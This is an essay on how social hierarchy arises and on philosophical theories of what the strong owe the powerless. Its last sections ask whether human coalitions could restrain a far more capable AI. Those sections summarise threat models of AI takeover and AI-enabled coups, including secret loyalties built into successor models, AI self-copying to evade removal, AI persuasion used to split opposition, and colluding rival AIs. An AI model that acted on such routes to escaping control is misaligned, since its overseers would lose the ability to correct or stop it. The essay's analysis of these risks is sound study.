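People grant influence unequally when they are free to choose. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, had 800 people in groups of ten judge whether a picture contained more blue or yellow dots. In 40 of the 50 rounds, participants also picked a group member to copy, after seeing how accurate each had recently been and how often others had copied them. The number of times people were copied had an average Gini coefficient of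 0.47. In a simulation, sensitivity to prestige as strong as the participants' produced very unequal influence. However, participants could choose someone else to copy in each of these rounds, and popular members gained no power to punish or tax them.

Larger groups may also become hierarchical without anyone's consent. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* presents a model in which aggressive individuals become more common as groups grow. In *Phase transition from egalitarian to hierarchical societies*, Caticha, Calsaverini and Vicente (2018) base their model on the effort of remembering who gets along with whom. A band of 15 contains 105 pairs of people, while a village of 150 contains 11,175. There, larger brains favor equality and larger groups favor hierarchy, which would produce the U-shaped history. Since all these mechanisms link size with hierarchy, researchers can't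 tell from that link whether early followers wanted leaders.

### How accepted leaders become despots

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, combined the benefits of having a leader with the cost of leaving one. They simulated 50 patches of land with about 20 people on each, none of whom wanted a leader at first. Three traits, which children usually copied from a parent, matter most:

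- whether a person wants a leader
- the share of any surplus that the person would keep as leader
- the largest share that the person would let a leader keep before moving away

In each generation, chance picks a leader from the people on a patch who want one. The group then tries to produce a surplus, for instance by building an irrigation canal. Coordination gets harder as the group grows:

Chance of success = e^(−g × group size)

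In the main example, g is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one. Without a leader, a group of 20 succeeds 14 percent of the time and a group of 40 succeeds 2 percent of the time. With a leader, the rates rise to 82 and 67 percent.

The leader shares part of the surplus, which lets the patch support more people, and keeps the rest, which lets him have more children. In a successful group of 40, a leader who keeps a tenth of the surplus has about 1.8 times as many children as a follower, and one who keeps half has about 3.2 times as many. His children stay on the patch, so one of them is more likely to lead next. Followers' children leave if he took more than they would tolerate, but some die on the way.

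In the model, leaderless groups grew from about 20 people to about 40 and then stalled because they could no longer produce a surplus reliably. After people who wanted a leader appeared and spread, groups reached about 80. Followers could benefit even when the leader kept much of the surplus, since the group would seldom have produced one without a leader. When leaders improved the chance of success only slightly, leaderless living prevailed.

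Powers and Lehmann conclude that despotism requires two conditions. One is that the growing groups crowd out leaderless living. People with and without leaders compete for the same land, so in the model a lone person who rejects leaders can expect:

Children = 2 ÷ (1.05 + 0.03 × number of neighbors who have a leader)

With 20 such neighbors, this person has 1.2 children on average, so leaderless living can spread again. With 80, the average is 0.6, and leaderless living dies out. The tipping point is about 32 neighbors. In simulations where the surplus supported few extra people, hierarchy appeared but did not last.

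The other condition is that leaving is dangerous. When nobody died while moving, followers left readily and leaders shared most of the surplus. When a fifth of those who moved died, followers put up with much more before leaving, and leaders kept much more of the surplus.

Powers and Lehmann also included a number, β<sub>r</sub>, that limits how many extra children a leader can gain from the surplus. It partly represents followers' power to resist, so they expect it to be low where followers can form coalitions against a leader and high where they can't. When they raised it without changing the cost of leaving, leaders kept more. Both results fit the power-parity view. But β<sub>r</sub> also depends on the environment, and the model fixes its value instead of letting followers decide whether to resist.

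Powers and Lehmann describe followers as tolerating despotism voluntarily, which is more accurate for early followers than for later ones. Early followers could live without a leader but did worse that way, meaning that they had fewer surviving children. Their descendants no longer have that choice, because the large groups their ancestors joined have displaced leaderless living. Powers and Lehmann acknowledge that people's health seems to have declined when farming began, even as populations grew.

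They cite the Purrón dam in ancient Mexico as an example. A faction that wanted power organized the building of the dam, which farmers needed for water. The population then grew, the faction had its followers build a larger dam, and its members began trading surpluses for prestige goods. But irrigation does not always require such leaders. Hooper and colleagues cite a 1978 review by the archaeologist Timothy Earle, who found that farmers could often build very large systems bit by bit and maintain them household by household. Only defense, water rights and disputes seemed to require a powerful leader.

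### Leaders who come and go

A leadership position can also persist even though its holder changes often. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) simulated 50 identical people who trade status, which stands for wealth, prestige and authority. Each person must keep three relationships that they chose, and can also be chosen by others. At every step, people put a fifth of their status into their relationships. The chosen person receives a fraction q of what each relationship holds, and the chooser receives the rest. People sometimes replace their least valuable relationship with a random new one.

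If q is 0.5, both sides get the same amount. As Bryden and colleagues raised q, the group went through three phases. At first nobody stood out for long, then single leaders rose and fell, and finally one or two leaders stayed on top permanently. At a q of 0.532, the group had exactly one leader 98 percent of the time, but the average leader lasted 0.35 percent of the simulation. Another person quickly filled each vacancy, much as one alpha chimpanzee replaces another.

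Slightly unequal exchanges can therefore lead to one-person rule without force or differences in ability. Bryden and colleagues suggest that stored food and weapons made exchanges more unequal in the Neolithic, the period when farming began. Their model doesn't explain that change, because they chose the level of inequality, q, themselves. The model also rules out the forager's usual remedy, because people in it can change partners but can't go without them.

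### Revolt, guards and rules

These models make it plausible that hierarchy can begin by consent and persist once followers can neither leave nor resist, but they don't establish that it happened this way. Perret and colleagues chose values that would allow a tribe to grow into a small chiefdom, and Bryden and colleagues had no data to test their model against. Simon Powers also co-wrote four of the models, so their agreement doesn't come from independent teams.

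The largest omission from Powers and Lehmann's model is revolt, since followers can leave a greedy leader but can't overthrow him. In the coalition model of Gavrilets and colleagues, people can fight a bully together but can't leave the group. A model with both options could show whether despotism arises when followers lose just one of them or only when they lose both.

Real followers may also be less compliant than simulated ones. In Vehrencamp's model, a subordinate stays for anything slightly better than leaving, but people in ultimatum games often refuse small shares. If followers would likewise rather take a loss than accept an insulting share, a leader has to offer them more than they would get by leaving.

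Other omissions may make despotism look harder to establish than it is. Simulated leaders turn their surplus into children, but a real leader could spend it on guards, who would make escape and revolt more dangerous. Powers and Lehmann keep the difficulty of leaving and resisting fixed, however much the leader has taken.

Institutions could either strengthen hierarchy or limit it. The only rules in these models punish followers who don't contribute. The models leave out term limits for leaders, which the Crow had, and councils that can overrule a leader. A ruler could also break his promise to share once his followers could no longer enforce it.

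Archaeologists could test the proposed sequence by comparing early settlements that had leaders to neighboring settlements of the same period that did not. If hierarchy began by consent, ordinary people in the settlements with leaders should at first have eaten at least as well as their neighbors and raised more children. This advantage should have shrunk as free land ran out. If leaders took power by force, ordinary people could have been worse off than their neighbors from the start.

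## Philosophical arguments on whether justice needs equal power

In the models of how hierarchy returns, what followers get depends on their power to leave, fight or withhold their help. Some philosophers argue that what the strong *owe* the weak also depends on this power. Others reply that justice matters most to people who lack it.

### Hobbes on natural equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on how easily people can kill one another. In *Leviathan* (1651), he observes that the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". The Hadza's poisoned arrows are an example of the first, and the coalitions Boehm describes are an example of the second. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind than in strength.

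Hobbes argues that because anyone can kill anyone else, nobody is secure enough to claim a benefit that others can't claim too. He thinks that without a common power over them, people live in a war of all against all, where there is no law and so nothing is unjust. Everyone has a reason to end this war, so they would agree to obey a sovereign who settles their quarrels and keeps the peace.

If nobody could poison, ambush or outnumber one particular man, the others would still fear one another and so have a reason to accept a ruler. But the invulnerable man would have no reason to give up anything, so not everyone would have a reason to accept the same limits. Hobbes acknowledges this later in the book, where he bases God's right to rule on irresistible power and adds that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule.

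Hobbes assumes that people are naturally equal, but his argument doesn't lead to an equal society, since his contract sets up a ruler with almost unlimited authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* notes that if life without a contract is bad enough, this kind of reasoning can justify totalitarian rule. Many foragers can also kill one another by stealth, yet they live without rulers, so equal vulnerability is compatible with very different political systems.

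### Hume's weaker creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, exists only because it is useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he defends this by imagining situations in which the rules would be useless. Nobody would need property if nature provided everything in abundance, or promises if people cared about others as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, survivors may take whatever will save them, and a good man stranded among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword.

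Ordinary life lies between these extremes, with moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Philosophers call the conditions that make justice possible and necessary the "circumstances of justice". Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that Hume listed only these two conditions in his earlier *Treatise*. In the *Enquiry* he added a third, some degree of equality in power.

To illustrate the third condition, Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it can never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently. But we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. His argument has five steps:

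1. Rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful to society.
2. A society requires some equality of power among its members.
3. The creatures can't resist, so the strong lose nothing by taking from them.
4. Rules against taking from them would therefore be useless.
5. So the strong owe them kindness but not justice.

The fourth step is the weakest, because such rules would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume can call them useless only by ignoring the creatures' interests, on the grounds that the creatures are too weak to belong to society. His comparison with a world of perfect kindness obscures this problem. The rules are useless in that world because nobody needs protection, whereas the creatures need protection but can't enforce it.

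Baier also notes that children have rights under laws they did not make, so a group can have rights without the power to shape the rules. She suggests a more charitable reading, in which Hume means only that the weak can't depend on the rules of the strong to protect them. This claim is easier to defend, but it is a prediction about how the strong will behave and leaves open what they owe the weak.

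Hume's claim is also narrower than "might makes right". He doesn't permit cruelty, and he doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong. Creatures that were weak individually but dangerous together would not fit his description. He also doesn't accept that any human group fits it. He writes that their superiority over American Indians "tempted" Europeans to imagine themselves in this position. In every country, he says, men acting together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, but women can usually break up this alliance through their influence over men. Baier thinks relations between men and women led Hume to add the third condition.

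Hume doesn't think justice requires equal shares, even among equals. He concedes that unequal division takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives the rich. But he argues that differences in skill and effort would soon upset an equal division, and that only an intrusive and potentially tyrannical authority could restore it. Foragers limit inequality without a central authority, though in groups far smaller than the nations Hume had in mind.

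### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier included a similar condition in a theory of bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to show that even a selfish person has reason to accept moral limits. When everyone directly pursues their own interest, they often all end up worse off than they could be. People disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves can avoid this. For Gauthier, morality consists of the limits that such people would agree to in a fair bargain.

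Suppose Ann can grow 6 sacks of grain alone and Ben can grow 2, but together they can grow 12. Cooperation adds 4 sacks. If Ann got all of this gain, she would have 10 sacks, and if Ben got it, he would have 6. In a 2013 revision of his theory, Gauthier compares bargains by each person's proportionate gain:

Proportionate gain = (what the person gets − what they would have alone) ÷ (the most they could get − what they would have alone)

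If Ann gets 9 sacks and Ben gets 3, their proportionate gains are 3 ÷ 4 and 1 ÷ 4. Gauthier selects the bargain that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. That bargain gives Ann 8 sacks and Ben 4, so each has a proportionate gain of one half. His original rule minimizes the largest proportion of the possible gain that anyone has to concede, and it gives the same result here. The table shows what happens when Ben has less to contribute.

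| | Ann alone | Ben alone | Together | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben contributes a lot | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben contributes a little | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben contributes nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row there is no gain to divide, so giving Ben even one sack would leave Ann worse off than she would be without him. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes Gauthier's conclusion that people who lower the average level of well-being in a society are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory".

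Gauthier is more generous to people who can contribute. In the first row, a dominant partner of the kind Vehrencamp described would leave Ben with the 2 sacks he could grow alone, but Gauthier gives him half of the gain as well. Gauthier also rules out threats through what he calls the Lockean proviso, which bars anyone from entering the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. Without this rule, Ann could threaten to steal Ben's 2 sacks. The bargain would then start from 8 sacks for Ann and none for Ben, and an even split of the gain would leave them with 10 and 2.

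Part of the case for the proviso is that people are unlikely to keep an agreement that began with coercion. This gives Ann a reason to respect the proviso if Ben can leave, take revenge or work badly, but not if she can force him to work and watch him while he does it. Being useful therefore protects Ben only if he can withhold his work. Hume's creatures could follow orders, so they might have been very useful to their masters without having any bargaining power.

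The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to include people who can't contribute. Lawrence Becker proposed an insurance scheme that would guarantee care to anyone who needs it. But people who know they are healthy have little selfish reason to pay the same premiums as people who are already disabled. Andrew Cohen's proposal relies on a third party. If Bob will cooperate with Jane only when she treats his dog Rosko well, she takes on duties to Rosko. This protects the dog only while Bob cares about him and Jane needs Bob's cooperation.

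Agreements among the strong can also harm the weak. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Charles Mills argued that white people had agreed among themselves, often only implicitly, to maintain white supremacy. Such an agreement can be fair to everyone who takes part and still help them exploit everyone else.

### Justice without reciprocity

The political philosopher Brian Barry used the term "justice as mutual advantage" for theories that derive justice from a bargain between selfish people of similar power. His main objection, which Lister (2010) summarizes in *Justice and Reciprocity*, is that these theories would justify rules that seem deeply unjust when one side is much stronger, because that side may gain more by dominating the other than by cooperating. Barry therefore rejected them in favor of "justice as impartiality", in which bargaining strength does not determine what is fair.

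Allan Gibbard replied that Barry had overlooked a middle position, in which people return good treatment on principle rather than as a strategy. Barry answered that this position still leaves out anyone who has no benefits to return.

Allen Buchanan criticized the same kind of theory, which he called "justice as self-interested reciprocity". He contrasted it with "subject-centered" justice, which depends on what a being is like rather than what it can do for others. He also objected that whether people count as contributors depends on how a society organizes cooperation, and that a theory that starts from contributions can't be used to judge whether that choice was just (quoted in Schmidtz 2012, *The Limits of Reciprocity*).

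Nussbaum gives examples of how such choices affect people with disabilities. Many wheelchair users can do their jobs if buildings have ramps. People without disabilities also depend on surroundings designed for them, such as stairs with steps low enough for them to climb. In the farming example, Ben might contribute nothing because of how Ann laid out the farm.

Better design can't enable everyone to contribute. Nussbaum describes Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, who will never walk, talk or read and will always need others to wash and feed her. Nussbaum argues that Sesha has a claim to care as a matter of justice. In her view, contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with that of whom the rules are for. If the two questions are separate, people like Sesha and many animals can have claims under rules they could never help to write.

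Nussbaum bases these claims on the dignity of living beings with needs. For humans, she wants institutions to guarantee everyone a minimum level of the means to live a decent life, so her theory protects the powerless without requiring equal shares. But she relies on people caring about others or about justice, whereas Gauthier offers even a selfish person a reason to be just. No theory discussed here both covers people who have no power at all and gives a purely selfish person a reason to respect them.

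### Rawls between Hume and the veil

John Rawls combined Hume's circumstances of justice with his own veil of ignorance. People behind the veil would not know whether they were Ann or Ben in the last row of the table, so they would have to consider that they might get nothing. Rawls argued that they would allow only inequalities that benefit the worst-off. So if Ann would grow 6 sacks however they were divided, she and Ben would get 3 each.

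Rawls lets the people behind the veil of ignorance know that their abilities are within the normal range, so none has to worry about being unable to contribute. Nussbaum traces this to his acceptance of Hume's condition that people be roughly equal, so that none can dominate the others. The veil prevents the strong from using their advantages against others covered by the agreement, but rough equality still helps determine whom the agreement covers. Rawls left severe disabilities to later legislation. He thought people owed animals compassion but not justice, much as Hume thought about the weak creatures he imagined.

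Samuel Freeman defends Rawls against this criticism. As Lister reports, Rawls held that we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, even if they can't retaliate or benefit others. Rawls called this capacity sufficient rather than necessary, so his view doesn't exclude people like Sesha. By this test, Hume's rational creatures could have a claim to justice despite their weakness. Rawls was less certain, and listed disability and animals among the problems on which his theory "may fail".

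Lister tries to keep reciprocity without excluding the powerless by distinguishing people who can't contribute from people who won't. On his account, duties not to kill or torture, and to rescue people in danger, don't depend on how others behave. The duty to share fairly does depend on it, because its purpose is to establish a relationship of mutual respect. Someone who could contribute but refuses shows disrespect, while a severely disabled person who can't contribute does not, so she keeps her claim to a fair share.

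### What the strong owe and what they will do

Even if Barry and Nussbaum are right about what the strong owe, the strong may not provide it. Hume writes that Europeans in America abandoned justice and "even" humanity, which he thought people owed to the weakest creatures. The strong may also do more than a theory requires. Rawls placed animals outside justice, but in 2000 the Kerala High Court in India upheld a government order protecting circus animals and called them "beings entitled to dignified existence".

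The convergence and power-parity views are about what the strong will do, so someone can agree with Barry that fairness should not depend on power and still expect the strong to stop being fair once the weak can't resist. To support the convergence view, a moral argument needs a further premise, such as that intelligent beings tend to discover what they owe others and then act on it. Gauthier provides such a premise by appealing to self-interest, but it applies only between people who can benefit one another. Hume thought people extend justice to other societies as they learn how useful it is to deal with them. This gives no reason to expect justice to reach those who have nothing to offer.

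A prediction about how the strong will behave doesn't settle what they owe the powerless. Even if the strong always exploited the powerless, Barry and Nussbaum could still call the exploitation unjust. Hume and Gauthier connect behavior and obligation more closely because they base justice on its usefulness, so a change in power can change what the strong owe as well as what they do.

Nussbaum does offer some evidence about behavior, citing the growing inclusion of disabled people as a sign that people pursue justice for its own sake. In 1975, for example, the US Congress gave children with disabilities an enforceable right to a suitable public education, although the children had no power to demand it. But the law followed successful lawsuits by advocates, who did have power. The law shows that some people will use their power to help the weak, as do the experiments in which proposers treated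 completely powerless responders better than slightly powerful ones. It is much weaker evidence about how the strong would act if nobody else could hold them to account.

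## Whether human coalitions could restrain a far more capable AI

An AI far more capable than people could put humans in the position of Hume's imaginary creatures, who were too weak ever to resist. People who are weak individually can be dangerous when they act together, but whether they could threaten such an AI depends on how much their numbers would matter and whether they could still organize. The danger could come from an AI with its own aims or from a few people who control one, and a restraint that works in one case might not work in the other.

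### How many people it would take

In the coalition model of Gavrilets and colleagues, a group's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. Suppose an AI is k times as strong as one person. Alone, it has a strength of k, while n people of strength 1 have a joint strength of n². The sides are even when:

n² = k, so n = √k

If strength grows only in proportion to numbers, as in a series of duels, the break-even point is n = k.

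| AI's strength compared with one person | People needed, squared rule | People needed, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 10 billion |

With these numbers, people have only an even chance. For a nine-in-ten chance, they need three times as many people under the squared rule and nine times as many under the proportional one.

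Under the squared rule, a thousand people could match an AI a million times as strong as any of them, but only if they can all attack at once. An AI that runs in guarded data centers is more like the bully behind a narrow gate, so the last column may be closer to the truth. Nobody has measured k for an AI, and a single number may not describe a system that plans far better than any person but can't lift a box.

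The table also assumes a single AI, but a developer can run many copies of the same system. If m copies are each k times as strong as a person, the break-even number of people is m × √k under the squared rule and m × k under the proportional one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) estimates that a leading AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, each working about five times a person's hours. The estimate assumes that AI will by then use computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A billion copies, each as strong as one person, would match a billion people. If each were 100 times as strong, matching them would take 10 billion people even under the squared rule, which is more than are alive.

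Squaring works against people when AI copies outnumber them. A million people facing 10 million copies of equal individual strength would have a 9 percent chance of winning under the proportional rule and a 1 percent chance under the squared rule. But copies need chips and electricity, so whoever controls the supply of either can limit their number.

People must also be able to form the coalition. An AI that monitored most communication could discover a plot before anyone acted on it, and an AI could also persuade or frighten people out of joining. Under the squared rule, a coalition that loses half its members loses three quarters of its strength. Two hundred people facing an AI 10,000 times as strong as one person would have an 80 percent chance of winning, but only a 50 percent chance if half of them didn't join.

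### Foragers' sanctions applied to an AI

Foragers can usually stop a bully without fighting him, but each of their milder methods depends on something about him or his situation that might not be true of an AI or the people who command it.

| Sanction | What it would need to work on an AI | What it would need to work on people who command an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | The AI responds to objections, or its developers do | They care what others think, and others can find out what they did |
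| Refusing to cooperate | The AI needs human work or consent | They need work or consent from people outside their circle |
| Desertion | People can use another AI or live well without one | Staff, customers and citizens have somewhere else to go |
| Removal | Someone can stop every copy | Enough force or legal authority remains outside their control |

People may be less inclined to criticize an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to change an AI's opinion because they thought it couldn't really hold one. An AI's developers can still retrain it in response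 to complaints, but then the criticism influences the developers rather than the AI.

A Mbuti band can restrain a go-between by refusing to cooperate, because he can do little without the band. Refusal has also restrained governments, when soldiers would not fire or workers went on strike. If an AI could do the soldiers' and workers' jobs, a ruler would lose much less when they refused.

Desertion requires a workable alternative. A customer can change AI companies, but a country that depends on foreign AI may have few suppliers to choose from. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that if the United States denies advanced AI to Britain, Japan and similar countries, their only credible alternative is to turn to China. Living without AI may also become harder as everyone else adopts it. Leaderless people face a similar problem in Powers and Lehmann's model, where neighbors with leaders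 crowd them off the land.

Removal has already worked in a simple case. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled them for every customer within hours. But Anthropic controlled the computers, chose to comply, and didn't have to destroy every copy of the models. Removal would have been much harder if an AI had copied itself to computers elsewhere, or if the order had been aimed at the government's own leaders.

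### Rulers who need nobody

In the pessimistic case, people could lose power without an AI attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Voting and boycotts give people some explicit control, but this dependence protects them even when they do nothing.

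Kulveit and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as AI replaces people in one role after another. They point out that states funded mainly by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. A state funded by the profits of AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse an order. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind competitors that didn't.

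In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose influence over what happens. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't meet their basic needs. Vehrencamp's model describes the same mechanism on a small scale. When a pair of animals becomes more productive, the subordinate gains nothing if its outside option, meaning what it could get by leaving, stays the same. For humans, the outside option would shrink.

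Oil states are only a partial precedent, because even they needed human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that every society so far has depended on people, so their argument extends a pattern beyond all recorded cases. People might own shares in AI companies, or vote themselves part of the profits while votes still count, but that income would replace their lost wages without restoring their ability to strike.

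Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more worried about deliberate seizures of power. Even dictators have always needed many people to obey them, much as an alpha chimpanzee needs allies. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person, who could use it to replace even his own supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing.

An AI-enabled coup could become possible without anyone intending it at first. During a military crisis, a government might hurry to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, the robots may follow an illegal order. The head of an AI company could also have its systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would later pass it on to military systems. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the plotters would not need to control the whole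 army.

These scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Two of the three routes Forethought describes also require governments or armies to rely on such AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think precautions could make the risk very low if they are in place before AI reaches that point.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could control an AI that governed them under a limited mandate. Rost makes the case easier by assuming that the AI is trying to do its job and that humans have the legal right to overrule or dismiss it. The arrangement still fails four of six tests for structural reasons:

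- Citizens can't judge the AI's reasons if no human mind can follow them.
- They can't effectively contest its decisions.
- Its mandate keeps growing, because it outperforms human institutions at nearly everything.
- A single AI is a single point of failure.

Rost thinks the first two problems need new political theory, while better institutions might solve the last two. Meeting the other two tests, accountability and the ability to correct the AI, depends more on technical progress.

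Rost argues that the checks on a central bank can make up for one another's weaknesses. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still compare inflation with the target, question its governors and eventually replace them. But all of these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's work for themselves. If overseers couldn't do this for an AI, the checks would all weaken at once. A forager camp depends on the same ability, since its members can mock, desert or kill a bully only if they recognize what he is doing.

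People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it, so they may be able to control some things they don't understand. Rost suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can check its results. But a very capable AI could also influence the measures by which people judge it.

### Whether an AI could talk a coalition apart

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could divide its opponents. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

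Debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. AI was also better at raising money. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

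The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people to keep a coalition divided, which is easier if they consult it every day.

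In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Because a chatbot can't force anyone to have that conversation, Velez and colleagues think ordinary experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy.

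Openness about motives also helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment when they knew a chatbot was trying to change their minds. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale outside experiments and found none.

So current AI could probably win many arguments but would struggle to break up a determined opposition just by talking. None of these experiments involved people resisting something that was plainly harming them, and such people would probably be harder to persuade. Control over information is a subtler danger, which the experiments don't cover. Foragers learn about a bully from one another, but if people learned most of what they knew through AI systems, whoever controlled those systems could keep them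 from discovering that they had a common complaint.

### The case for restraint

Greater ability does not usually free people from control. Brilliant people obey laws that less brilliant people wrote, and legislators oversee experts who know far more than they do. An organization can also accomplish things that none of its members could do or even understand alone. But even the most brilliant person has one body, needs other people and can't be copied. This precedent is therefore most reassuring for an AI only somewhat more capable than its overseers, or one that still depends on them.

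People could also use AI systems to check one another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar adds that courts, legislatures and investigative journalists should have access to the best systems. A judge could then use an equally capable AI to help understand a government's AI.

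AI systems can help restrain one another only if they are independent. Many copies of one model, or several models descended from it, could share a hidden loyalty. Rival AIs might also reach a fair bargain with each other and leave people out, like the powerless third player in the game Güth and Kocher describe.

People would be safer if rival AIs needed their support, as rival chimpanzees need allies. The coalition formula gives an absurd estimate of how much that support would help. It multiplies the members' average strength by the square of their number, so by this formula one ordinary person who joined an AI would double its strength.

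Another reason for hope is that people can act while they still have power. The Forethought essay advises weaker countries to bargain now, because the United States still needs their chip-making equipment and diplomatic support. They could ask for guaranteed access to advanced AI and, later, for the means to disable American data centers if that access ended. They could have less to offer with each year of delay. Workers and voters can likewise demand legal protection or a share of the profits more effectively while others still depend on them.

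How much time human coalitions have is disputed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on how fast AI improves. Even if AI designed new drugs overnight, clinical trials would still take years. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on how AI systems behave.

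In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as a separate species. If they are right, the comparison with Hume's creatures is misleading, and the parties to worry about are the companies and governments that use AI.

Slow change would give people time to notice a problem and organize, but it would not answer the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual and proceeds through institutions that keep working. A government might take decades to replace its soldiers and still end up needing none. Hadshar also doubts that institutions will keep setting the pace of change, because their checks developed for human speeds and AI could eventually do the work of the officials who slow things down. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will keep the jobs that now give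 them a veto.

People appear willing to act. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 US copyright lawsuits over the material companies use to train AI. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them.

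People give up almost nothing by signing, and the lawsuits are mostly about the plaintiffs' own work. Both resemble the criticism and complaints that foragers try first, and are weak evidence of how many people would strike or disobey if they had much to lose. Hadshar gives several reasons why people might fail to act together even if almost nobody wanted a small group to take control. Events could move too fast, or people might not recognize what was happening until it was too late. Wars and unemployment could distract them. Those with some influence might accept a large payment to stay out of the way.

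### Language models with powerless partners

If people could no longer restrain an AI, they would depend on how it chose to treat them. Researchers have looked for clues by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play bargaining games. The dictator game is the most relevant, because one player divides a sum of money and the other can do nothing about it.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues asked eight language models to divide an amount such as $10 between themselves and another participant. They used ten wordings of the request and repeated each ten times. Most models usually split the money evenly, while people give away about 28 percent on average. When the split was uneven, the models usually gave away more than half, except for Qwen, a small Chinese model that was more often selfish.

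Some models were very consistent, but others changed their answers for trivial reasons. Gemini, for example, was far more generous with "BTC" than with "Bitcoin", though the two are the same thing. The instructions a company gives its model before any conversation also affected generosity. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to give the safe answer, or may have no interests of their own. If they have no interests, their generosity would be nearly meaningless, because they give up nothing when they give away imaginary dollars.

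In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a version of Meta's Llama gave away 46.4 percent by default, 49.1 percent when the researchers told it to be generous, and 22.1 percent when they told it to be selfish. They then found patterns of activity inside the model that differed between the generous and selfish instructions. Strengthening the generous patterns moved the model's choices toward an even split, and reversing them moved its choices toward giving nothing.

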